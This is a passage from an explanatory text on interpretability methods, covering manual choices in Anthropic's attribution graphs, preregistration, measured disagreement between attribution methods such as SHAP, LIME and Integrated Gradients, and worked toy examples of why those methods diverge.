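The claim that no true reason exists is the most disputable step, since the green lower half is plainly the reason in the case of the made-up cow classifier. But the argument works without that claim, as long as the applicant can't find out what the reason is. Goethals and colleagues point out that an explanation chosen to suit the provider can still be technically correct, so checking its truth won't expose the choice. Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can eliminate methods that ignore the model altogether. They think this still leaves the bank with too much discretion, and that testing the model's decisions directly would usually serve the applicant better.

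### Manual choices in attribution graphs

Similar choices arise in work on language models. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps inside a model that lead from one prompt to one output. Anthropic researchers introduced the current form in two companion papers, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They mainly studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024 that newer models have since overtaken.

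A single neuron in such a model often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a substitute for part of the network, built from up to 30 million features that are easier to interpret. In the graph for a prompt, most nodes are active features, and the arrows show the direct effects of one node on another. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The simplified diagram shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce the answer.

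An analyst has to make several decisions to get a diagram that simple. One is how much of the graph to prune. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a single prompt about an acronym, where the completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph still accounts for:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
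| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The analyst then labels the remaining features and merges related ones into groups. Ameisen and colleagues say that the grouping strategy "depends on the analysis at hand". In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different ways, and the team merged them because only the initial D mattered there. For a question about Michael Jordan, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" group responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The team tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. They concede that grouping by hand "likely loses information".

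The choice of prompts is also subjective. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the successes, call them "undoubtedly a biased sample", and describe their diagrams as "subjectively determined simplifications". This is unusually candid, as most heatmap papers include no comparable figure for how many pictures the author discarded.

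The team also tested the diagrams, and finalized the labels and groups before measuring the results. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, and the model named other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features made it answer "Sacramento". A badly chosen grouping would probably have failed these tests, so the human judgement in the diagram matters less than it would in an untested one.

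Ameisen and colleagues still had some freedom in the acronym experiment. For each group, they chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output, so those effect sizes are best cases. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that some internal effects match the graph by construction, and they put most weight on changes in the model's output.

*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses a language model to group the features. On automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as human ones, and they included the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. This is a strong result, but the researchers already knew the intermediate step, so it does not show how well the groups match the mechanism in less familiar cases. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* instead sorts features by fixed thresholds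 on their responses to test prompts. Both approaches make grouping less work and less dependent on one analyst's judgment, but someone still chooses the instructions or thresholds and can still choose which graphs to publish.

### Claims that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that an experiment could refute. "The network recognises cows by their heads" is too vague to refute. A better version would be "In at least 80 of 100 randomly drawn cow photographs, covering the head lowers the cow score more than covering an equal area of grass." Someone who has never seen the heatmap can check this claim and may find it false. Mira and Tom would have to make opposite predictions, so at most one of them could be right.

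Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* why a neuron's label is a hypothesis. Suppose every doctor in a translation model's training data is male and every male person is a doctor. A neuron that responds to "doctor" then also responds to "male", and no example from that data can show which label is right. The choice matters because only the "doctor" label would suggest that the model infers gender from profession. A researcher needs sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs to decide between the two labels.

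Lee and colleagues consider causal methods better than heatmaps at producing refutable claims, but not yet good enough. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may appear to control the same behaviour.

Even when claims are refutable, an analyst can test twenty and report only one. Psychology had this problem, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends learning from its reforms, which included preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before they see the results. *Rigor in AI* (2025) also lists preregistration as a way to improve reporting, and criticizes papers that illustrate generative models with "uncommonly compelling examples". The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) requires researchers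 to fix the model version, settings and exact prompts, disclose pilot tests, and separate planned analyses from exploratory ones. A similar template for heatmaps would fix the question, the method with its baseline and display settings, the rule for selecting photographs, and the result that would count against the claim.

Preregistration works because the data don't exist yet, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out, but anyone can query a released model repeatedly. Mira could run all six methods, pick her favourite, and then register it. The paper proposes registering the analysis for a model that has not come out yet. For an image classifier, an analyst could register before training finishes, or commit to photographs that nobody has taken yet. Hinns and colleagues suggest declaring the random seeds in advance or combining results over many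 seeds.

These measures limit selection, but none makes a method faithful. Even if Mira registers the outline-tracing method in advance and applies it to a random sample of photographs, her maps will still highlight the cow when the model is using the grass.

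## How far explanations of the same model disagree

Mira and Tom's six conflicting maps were made up, but researchers have measured how often real explanations conflict. They have studied three kinds of inconsistency, which are easy to confuse because each shows up as two pictures that don't match.

| Inconsistency | What stays the same | What changes | Harmless reason for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
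| Disagreement between methods | Model and input | Explanation method | The methods measure different quantities |
| Instability | Model and method | Random samples, or a slight change to the input | The model itself responds differently to the changed input |
| Difference between equally accurate models | Method and input | Model | The models use different evidence |

Explanations of equally accurate models can differ because the models rely on different features. If one classifier recognises cows by their heads and another by the grass, a faithful method should produce two different maps. These differences still matter to anyone trying to learn about cows rather than about one classifier. They also matter to a rejected loan applicant, because the reason given may depend on which model the lender chose.

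### Six measures of agreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists from three American technology and finance companies to find out what practitioners count as disagreement. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreement. The team recruited through mailing lists for explainable machine learning, so these figures describe specialists rather than data scientists in general.

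Almost all of the participants (24) thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. Instead, they checked whether two explanations had the same top features (21 people), the same signs (19) and the same order (18). Sixteen also checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Let $T_k(A)$ be the $k$ features with the largest attributions in explanation $A$, ignoring sign. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

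$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. With $r_A(f)$ as the position of feature $f$ in explanation $A$, that is

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{f \in T_k(A) \cap T_k(B) : r_A(f) = r_B(f)\}|}{k}$$

Sign agreement requires the two attributions to have the same sign instead of the same position. Signed rank agreement requires both.

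The other two measures use a set of features that the user picks, which may be all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. For $n$ features without ties, where $d_f$ is the difference between the two positions of feature $f$, the formula is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_f d_f^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

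Suppose two methods explain why a model predicts that a borrower will default. Method A ranks the features in the order age, income, debt, tenure. Method B ranks them income, age, tenure, debt. Both methods give income a negative attribution, but A gives age a positive one and B a negative one. The first four measures use the top three features, and the last two use all four.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
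|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Age and income appear in both top threes | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Neither has the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Only income has the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | No feature matches in both respects | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Every feature moves by one position | 0.6 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Four of the six pairs keep their order | 0.67 |

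The same two explanations can therefore look fairly similar or completely different, depending on the measure. Krishna and colleagues also tried a version of rank agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, which would score this example 0.44 instead of 0.

Agreement scores also need to be compared with what chance would produce. If two methods ranked seven features at random, their top fives would share at least three features and 3.6 on average, which gives an average feature agreement of 0.71. Rank agreement would average only 1/7, or 0.14. Krishna and colleagues treat anything below 0.75 on either measure as a real disagreement, although random rankings almost reach that level on feature agreement.

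### Six methods on tables, text and images

The team then applied the measures to six methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by sampling. The study covered four datasets and six kinds of model, all small or old by current standards.

Two datasets, COMPAS and German Credit, were tables. COMPAS, named after a commercial tool that American judges use to estimate the risk of reoffending, has seven features for each of 4,937 defendants. German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants, so for those defendants the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders.

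The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Rank agreement fell as the researchers counted more of the top features, which suggests that methods agree most about the highest-ranked features. Rank agreement was also lower for German Credit, which has 20 features, than for COMPAS, which has seven. Chance explains some of that gap, because two random rankings match at a given position one time in 20 with 20 features and one time in seven with seven.

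Disagreement was stronger on text. The model was an LSTM, a neural network that processes text one word at a time, and it sorted news items into four topics. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement on the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average item, was below 0.1. This means that fewer than one in ten of those words had the same rank in both explanations, which is still above the chance level of roughly 0.02. Feature agreement reached 0.61 between the plain gradient and gradient times input, compared with about 0.25 by chance.

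In tests of the image classifier ResNet-18 on 1,449 photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of each photograph, agreed closely: feature agreement was 0.95, pairwise rank agreement 0.93, sign agreement 0.92, rank correlation 0.90, rank agreement 0.85 and signed rank agreement 0.82. The gradient methods, which scored individual pixels, hardly agreed. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

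Krishna and colleagues suggest that the level of detail explains the contrast. It probably does in part, but the comparison changes the methods and the level of detail together, so it can't separate their effects. The regions also made agreement easy because they came from hand-drawn outlines of objects. These usually divide a photograph into only a few pieces, and two methods have little room to differ in ranking three or four pieces. Agreement is much harder at the level of pixels, because two maps can highlight the same object and still rank its pixels very differently when positive and negative attributions sit side by side along an edge.

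Two methods that both highlight regions can also disagree. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) trained image classifiers to detect malaria parasites in pictures of single blood cells, then compared Grad-CAM with Score-CAM. Score-CAM weights each channel by the model's class score for the image masked by that channel. The two maps looked broadly alike, with the brightest area near the parasite, but subtracting one from the other left large connected patches. For one network the patches lay along the parasite's outer boundary, and for another they lay inside the parasite, where its structure helps to identify its stage of development. The maps from Integrated Gradients and SHAP differed in scattered specks instead. These observations rest on a few example images, but they show that a single agreement score can hide where two maps conflict.

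### How practitioners choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online survey of 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had already taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts, with each pair showing two methods' explanations of the same COMPAS prediction. In 68 per cent of responses, participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This figure doesn't show how common disagreement is, because the researchers picked the cases. In the main text, they describe choosing cases with high disagreement, but in an appendix they describe choosing the case with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods, which would favour agreement.

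About a third of the reasons people gave for choosing one explanation over another concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently its paper appeared. Another third were that one chart better matched the participant's intuition. In 23 per cent, participants said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking either chart against the model. When explanations disagreed, people shown KernelSHAP chose it 66.7 per cent of the time, while those shown gradient times input chose it 7 per cent of the time.

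The survey's best-known figure, that 86 per cent of practitioners use arbitrary rules or have no way to resolve disagreements, comes from 12 of the 14 participants who had met disagreement in their own work. Seven relied on rules of thumb such as a favourite method, five had no clear approach, and the other two proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the model. With so few people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 57 to 98 per cent.

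One response is to show users the conflict. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows LIME, two versions of SHAP and a set of if-then rules side by side for the same random forest. Three specialists found it useful for avoiding too much trust in a prediction. But the tool computes no agreement score, so users judge by eye whether the panels match and use their knowledge of the subject to settle conflicts. Mira and Tom could still each favour the panel that matched their expectations.

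### Reruns and small changes to the input

LIME and KernelSHAP give more similar results across reruns when they draw more random samples. Krishna and colleagues added samples until the attributions stabilized, which took 2,000 for tabular data, 500 for text and 100 for images. Sampling noise therefore explains little of the disagreement they measured. Running LIME with a small sample adds instability to that disagreement.

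Explanations can also change when the input changes, and taking more samples does not prevent this. Kanamugire and Djoumessi added noise or blur to their blood-cell images and compared each new Grad-CAM map with the map for the clean image. The rank correlation between the maps stayed above 0.9 under mild corruption and fell as the corruption grew. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 made the highlighted area fainter and wider but left it in place. At 0.5, the highlighted area moved. Blur changed the maps less because it preserves the parasite's overall shape.

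At the highest noise level, the accuracy of one network, EfficientNet-B0, fell to about 50 per cent, the same as guessing between infected and healthy. A Grad-CAM map that shifts away from the parasite may be accurate if the network can no longer detect it, so the shift under heavy noise is not clear evidence against the method. Intermediate noise levels are more worrying, because the map can drift while the prediction is still correct. Kanamugire and Djoumessi warn that a clinician would then see a correct answer with a misleading map and have no sign that anything was wrong. A better test would compare maps only where the class score had barely changed.

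Random noise is also a milder test than a deliberate attack, because an attacker can alter an image so that its saliency map changes but the model's prediction does not.

### Models that predict equally well

Retraining the same network is the smallest way to change a model. In *Agree to Disagree* (2022), Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed repeatedly trained the same networks on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, changing only the random seed, the order of the training data or the rate of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Accuracy barely changed between runs. They then computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions for each version.

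To compare two versions, they trained a simple classifier to guess which version an explanation came from. If its accuracy is $M$, the consistency of the pair is

$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

A classifier that can only guess has $M = 0.5$, which gives a consistency of 1. For digit networks with different seeds, the classifier was right about 97.5 per cent of the time, which gives a consistency of 0.05. Deep networks had an average consistency of about 0.33. Kernel methods, an older kind of model whose training involves much less randomness, reached 0.94.

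The 33 per cent figure may make the disagreement look worse than it is. Suppose one corner pixel always gets an attribution of 0.001 from one version and exactly 0 from the other. A classifier could then separate the two sets of maps perfectly, and consistency would be 0, even though no viewer could tell the maps apart. Watson and colleagues showed that retraining changes explanations detectably, but they did not show that a reader would draw a different conclusion.

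Re Depaolini and Hasson compared the maps more directly in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (April 2026). They used image networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures, based on 1,367 images with ratings from 25 people. They trained ten versions of each of six existing networks, with different seeds and data splits. The best networks' predictions correlated at about 0.63 with the human ratings. Because people differ in their ratings, even a perfect model could reach only about 0.82.

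The maps were mostly stable within an architecture. Grad-CAM maps from the ten versions had an average correlation of 0.99 in four architectures, 0.85 in EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 in DenseNet161. Agreement again depended on the measure used. In DenseNet161, the brightest 5 per cent of pixels had an intersection over union of only 0.41. The overall stability is less impressive because the researchers froze the original networks and trained only a small added part, so all ten versions shared the same image features. Watson and colleagues, by contrast, retrained their networks.

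Maps from different architectures were much less alike. Grad-CAM maps had low to moderate correlations on average, though they matched well for some images. When the researchers masked small patches around every pixel, the average correlations were close to zero for every pair of networks except the closely related VGG16 and VGG19, at 0.35. Maps from networks with similar scores highlighted different parts of the same picture, so a network can predict human judgements well without revealing which cues people use, as Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude.

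The largest comparison for tabular data is *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026), which trained five models on each of 24 datasets, with three random seeds. Four of the models were built from decision trees. One was a random forest, and the other three (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) used gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The fifth model was logistic regression, a linear model. The study compared SHAP attributions for every pair of models, using only test cases for which all five predicted the same class (68 per cent of cases on average). This produced 93,510 comparisons.

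The rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of pairs. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. In 76.8 per cent of pairs, the explanations differed in at least one of the top three features, which people read first. On census data, XGBoost's top features for predicting income were marital status, relationship and occupation, whereas logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would probably investigate only the logistic regression model, although both models had predicted the same class for the people in question.

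Part of the reason is that a linear model can't represent interactions. Its SHAP value for feature $j$ is simply

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight and $\bar{x}_j$ its average value. The attribution for education is the same however much work experience a person has. If experience makes education more valuable, a tree model can learn that, and its attribution for education will then depend on both. The two models can choose the same class for a person even though their underlying scores follow different rules, and in that case both explanations may be faithful.

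The size of the gap is less certain. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP, an exact algorithm, for the tree models and KernelSHAP, which relies on sampling, for logistic regression, so comparisons between tree models and logistic regression changed the algorithm as well as the model. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for every model on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's use of linear approximations, but the switch to a single algorithm could also have contributed.

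A follow-up experiment was meant to rule out randomness in training. On identical data, the explanations of two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost makes no random choices under its default settings, so the two models were almost certainly identical. The experiment was therefore a weak test, showing only that the same model gets the same explanation.

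Neural networks fit the paper's thesis less well:

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The explanations of two neural networks differed almost as much from each other as from those of a tree or linear model. For these networks, the kind of model has little effect on the explanation, and chance differences in training seem to matter nearly as much.

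### Why agreement does not prove correctness

Agreement between methods does not show that they are right, because they can share an error. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline both give a black dog's fur no importance, even if the classifier depends on it. These two methods were among the pairs that agreed strongly in the study by Krishna and colleagues. A majority vote that includes both counts nearly the same evidence twice.

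Consistency across retrained models can mislead in a similar way. The two VGG networks in the authenticity study had some of the most consistent Grad-CAM maps, with correlations of 0.99 between versions. Yet they had mostly learned to predict image quality, which people's authenticity ratings closely follow. Once the researchers removed the influence of quality, the networks' predictions correlated at only 0.01 and 0.03 with the authenticity ratings. A psychologist who chose the most consistent maps would have mistaken signs of quality for signs of authenticity, even though the maps may have been faithful to the networks.

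Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score that averages the rank correlations between several models' explanations of one case. When four models scored above 0.7, there was an 89 per cent chance that a fifth would agree with them, compared with 34 per cent when they scored below 0.5. A low score is a useful warning that another model would have given a different reason. But a high score predicts only more agreement, and all five models can rely on the same misleading feature in their shared training data.

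*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something a developer can adjust while training the model. Reducing it may help a company that needs one consistent account, and may also make the model simpler to explain. But if a model has been trained to make two methods agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that either is right.

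## Why attribution methods disagree

Two attribution methods can both do their sums correctly on the same model and still give different numbers. The following model is small enough to work through by hand:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + 2x_2)$$

An alarm has two smoke sensors. Its volume is the first sensor's reading plus twice the second's, up to a maximum of 1. Both sensors now read 1, so the volume is 1. The baseline is a room without smoke, where both sensors read 0 and the alarm is silent.

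### Four methods on one alarm

| Method | Attributions, baseline (0, 0) | Attributions, baseline (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (uses no baseline) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion, one sensor at a time | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1/3, 2/3) | (0, 0) |
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) |

The gradient is zero because the weighted readings add up to 3, far above the cap. A slightly higher or lower reading from either sensor leaves the volume at 1.

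Occlusion resets one sensor to 0 and leaves the other unchanged. Without the first sensor the sum is 2, and without the second it is 1. The volume stays at 1 either way, so occlusion gives neither sensor any credit.

Integrated Gradients raises both sensor readings together. When both read $t$, the sum is $3t$, which reaches the cap at $t = 1/3$. The slopes are 1 and 2 until then and zero afterwards, so they average 1/3 and 2/3 over the whole path.

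A sensor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the volume across the two orders in which the sensors can be switched on. Whichever sensor is switched on first raises the volume from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2. The more sensitive sensor gets no larger share, because either sensor alone is enough to reach the cap.

Suppose the baseline is instead (0, 1), a room where the second sensor already reads 1 and the volume is already 1. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the change in output from baseline to input among the sensors. Only the first sensor's reading changes, and above the cap it has no effect, so both methods give (0, 0). All four methods now agree, but the sensors still matter, because the alarm is silent when both read 0.

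Without the cap, the model would be $x_1 + 2x_2$, and with the original baseline all four methods would give (1, 2). So the disagreement depends on the model as well as the methods. The cap makes the effect of one sensor depend on the other, and the methods handle that dependence differently.

### The choices behind the numbers

Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices:

- the value function, which defines the model's output when some features are absent
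- the baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input
- the distribution of altered inputs
- the rule for passing credit back through a network's layers

The choice of baseline can change even the signs of attributions. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which switching from a zero baseline to an average-input baseline reversed the signs that Integrated Gradients gave most features. They count this as a failure only if researchers omit their baseline or present the result as the only possible one.

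Methods that hide regions of an image are just as sensitive to what replaces those regions. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, applied a single occlusion method to a network that detects floods in satellite radar images, varying only the patches and their replacements. The patches were squares or irregular superpixels, and the replacements included the lowest pixel value, the average of the background class, and the patch's own pixels, shuffled. Some of the resulting maps contradicted each other. Calm water looks dark on radar, so a patch filled with the lowest value may look like a flood rather than missing data.

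When features are correlated, "absent" has two common meanings. Suppose a model's output is $x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. Both are 0 in half the cases and 1 in the rest, so the average output is 1/2. When both are 1, the output is 1, and a Shapley calculation divides the 1/2 above the average between the two features.

- The interventional version fills in an absent feature from other cases, whatever the known features are. It gives (1/2, 0), because changing $x_2$ never affects the output.
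- The conditional version uses only cases that match the known features. Knowing that $x_2 = 1$ then reveals that $x_1 = 1$, so both features get equal credit and the result is (1/4, 1/4).

An auditor checking which columns a lending model uses needs the interventional version, while a statistician who wants to know which columns predict the model's decisions could reasonably prefer the conditional one. But the interventional version requires running the model on combinations that never occur, such as $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = 0$, where a complicated model's output may be meaningless. TreeSHAP can calculate either version, so readers can't tell which one a chart shows from the label "SHAP value" alone.

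Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ on the alarm because they use different paths. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that Shapley values are also an average over paths, but these paths change one feature at a time. For the alarm, the Shapley paths run along the edges of a square and give (1, 0) and (0, 1), while Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because $x_1$ is smaller all along the diagonal. Shapley values give each feature 1/2 because the output stays at 0 until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

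LIME's result depends on which altered inputs it samples and how heavily it weights them. The alarm has four versions: both sensors kept, either one removed, or both removed. If a LIME-style fit with a constant term weights all four equally, each sensor gets 1/2. If it weights the original at 1, each version with one sensor removed at 0.5 and the version with neither at 0.1, each sensor gets only 0.2, because the volume drops only when both sensors are gone and that case has very little weight. SmoothGrad has the same limitation. Its usual noise is at most 20 per cent of the range, so the readings almost never fall below the cap and the result stays at about (0, 0).

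*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats eight popular methods as simple approximations of the model near one input. The methods differ in the range of nearby inputs they cover, called the neighbourhood, and in how they measure error. No method is best for every neighbourhood. In the paper's experiments, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when inputs varied continuously, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when features were either kept or removed. This matches Krishna and colleagues' finding that the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients.

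The rule for passing credit through the layers can cause disagreement even when two networks compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare

$$g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The networks $g_1$ and $g_2$ give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the layers, gives (1.5, −0.5) for $g_1$ but (2, −1) for $g_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect, because the attributions depend on how the network is wired rather than on what it computes.

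### Interactions and the GRANITE method

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) reduces the causes of disagreement to two: how methods remove features, and how they divide the credit for interactions, which are effects that features have only in combination. A feature's pure effect is what it adds when no other feature is present. Its full effect, which occlusion of a single feature measures, is what it adds when all the others are present. Shapley values divide each interaction among the features involved.

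For comparison, a second model, $x_1 x_2$, sounds the alarm only when both sensors read 1. The input is again (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0).

| Measure | Either sensor is enough: $\min(1, x_1 + 2x_2)$ | Both are needed: $x_1 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pure effect | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Shapley value | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Full effect | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

The two alarms have identical Shapley values, although they behave very differently when a sensor fails. An engineer could tell them apart by subtracting the pure effect from the full effect. The difference is the interaction, which is −1 for the first alarm and +1 for the second. Herbinger and colleagues prove more generally that if two methods remove features in the same way, any difference between their attributions is a weighted sum of interactions.

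Their own toy model combines both causes:

$$f = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$$

Here $x_1$ averages zero, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_4$ tends to follow $x_3$. The pure effect of $x_1$ is zero because its positive and negative effects cancel out across the data, while its full effect is $3x_1x_2$. Among the cases with $x_2 = 1$, both effects are $3x_1$, so they agree. The pure effect of $x_4$ depends on whether the calculation accounts for its correlation with $x_3$. When $x_4 = 1$, the effect is 2 if the calculation ignores the correlation and about 2.76 if it includes it, because $x_3$ tends to be high when $x_4$ is. Separating the cases by $x_3$ removes this gap.

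GRANITE automates the splitting. It computes two kinds of explanation for a sample of cases, tries up to 40 cut points for each feature, and keeps the cut that leaves the least total disagreement in the two halves. It then repeats this within each half, as if growing a decision tree, until it reaches a depth limit or the regions become too small. Finally, it removes cuts that barely reduced the disagreement.

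Herbinger and colleagues tested this on models of hourly bicycle rentals from 2011 and 2012. One important cut separated working days from other days. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so a single average curve describes neither pattern. For a gradient-boosted tree model, the disagreement between pure and full effects fell to 30 per cent of its original size after one level of cuts, 12 per cent after two and 4 per cent after three. The disagreement due to correlated features fell to 11 per cent after three levels.

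The researchers measured these reductions on data they had not used to choose the regions. But GRANITE selects regions for agreement, so that agreement is no evidence that the explanations are correct. Splitting the data also changes the comparison. Every case in the working-day region is a working day, so that feature gets no credit there. Its influence is reflected in the region's definition instead, and a reader who sees only the bar chart might think the model ignores it. The method works best when effects change abruptly, because smooth changes can require many regions. So far the researchers have applied it only to tabular data.

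### Can two different maps both be right?

A natural reaction to two conflicting maps is that at most one of them can be right, so at least one must be wrong. This is a valid argument, but its premise fails whenever the methods answer different questions. In the alarm example:

- Would the volume change if one reading changed slightly? No, so the gradient is (0, 0).
- Would it fall if one sensor failed? No, so occlusion also gives (0, 0).
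- If smoke rose evenly at both sensors, how much of the increase in volume would come from each? One third and two thirds, as Integrated Gradients reports.

None of these answers contradicts the others.

Sarpong and Commey go too far in arguing that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that both methods share a value function, baseline, path and distribution of altered inputs. Occlusion and Shapley values make different choices, yet their results together show that either sensor can substitute for the other, and the two methods would agree if the cap were removed. Two exact methods that made all the same choices would always agree.

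The premise holds when both maps are meant to describe the same thing. $g_1$ and $g_2$ compute the same function, so DeepLIFT's attributions of (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1) can't both describe how that function depends on its inputs. Even then, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) raises the related objection that researchers who judge one method by its agreement with another assume that the other is nearly ideal.

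### Why husky, and compared with what?

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies the questions people bring to a saliency map by whether they name an alternative ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?" rather than just "Why husky?") and whether they concern a single class or a group of classes (as in "Why dog?"). Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat.

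Most methods explain a single number, so a researcher can change the question by changing that number. Suppose a visible snout adds 3 to both the husky score and the shih-tzu score, while pale eyes add 1 to the husky score only. With these two breeds as the only dogs, the same method gives three different results for the same photograph:

| Question | Number explained | Snout | Pale eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
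| Why husky? | Husky score | 3 | 1 |
| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Husky score minus shih-tzu score | 0 | 1 |
| Why dog? | Sum of both scores | 6 | 1 |

The snout is the strongest evidence for "husky" but is irrelevant to the choice between "husky" and "shih-tzu". An ordinary heatmap for "husky" would highlight the snout and could mislead someone who wanted to know why the model had not chosen "shih-tzu".

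Elisha and colleagues adapted existing methods in this way and devised four scores for the resulting maps. To calculate a score, they black out the top 10 per cent of pixels on the map, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent. They record the class probabilities each time and take the area under the resulting curve.

| Score | Example question | Good result as the marked pixels disappear |
|---|---|---|
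| Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) | Why convertible rather than sports car? | The sports car stays well ahead of the convertible |
| Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) | Why sports car and not other cars? | The sports car falls and the other cars rise |
| Pointwise Group Score (PGS) | Why car? | The average car class falls |
| Contrastive Group Score (CGS) | Why car and not truck? | Cars fall and trucks rise |

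The direction of the first score is easy to misread. If $A$ is the model's top class, $B$ is the runner-up from the same group and $x_\alpha$ is the image with a fraction $\alpha$ of its pixels blacked out, then

$$\mathrm{CCS} = \mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\,\big[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

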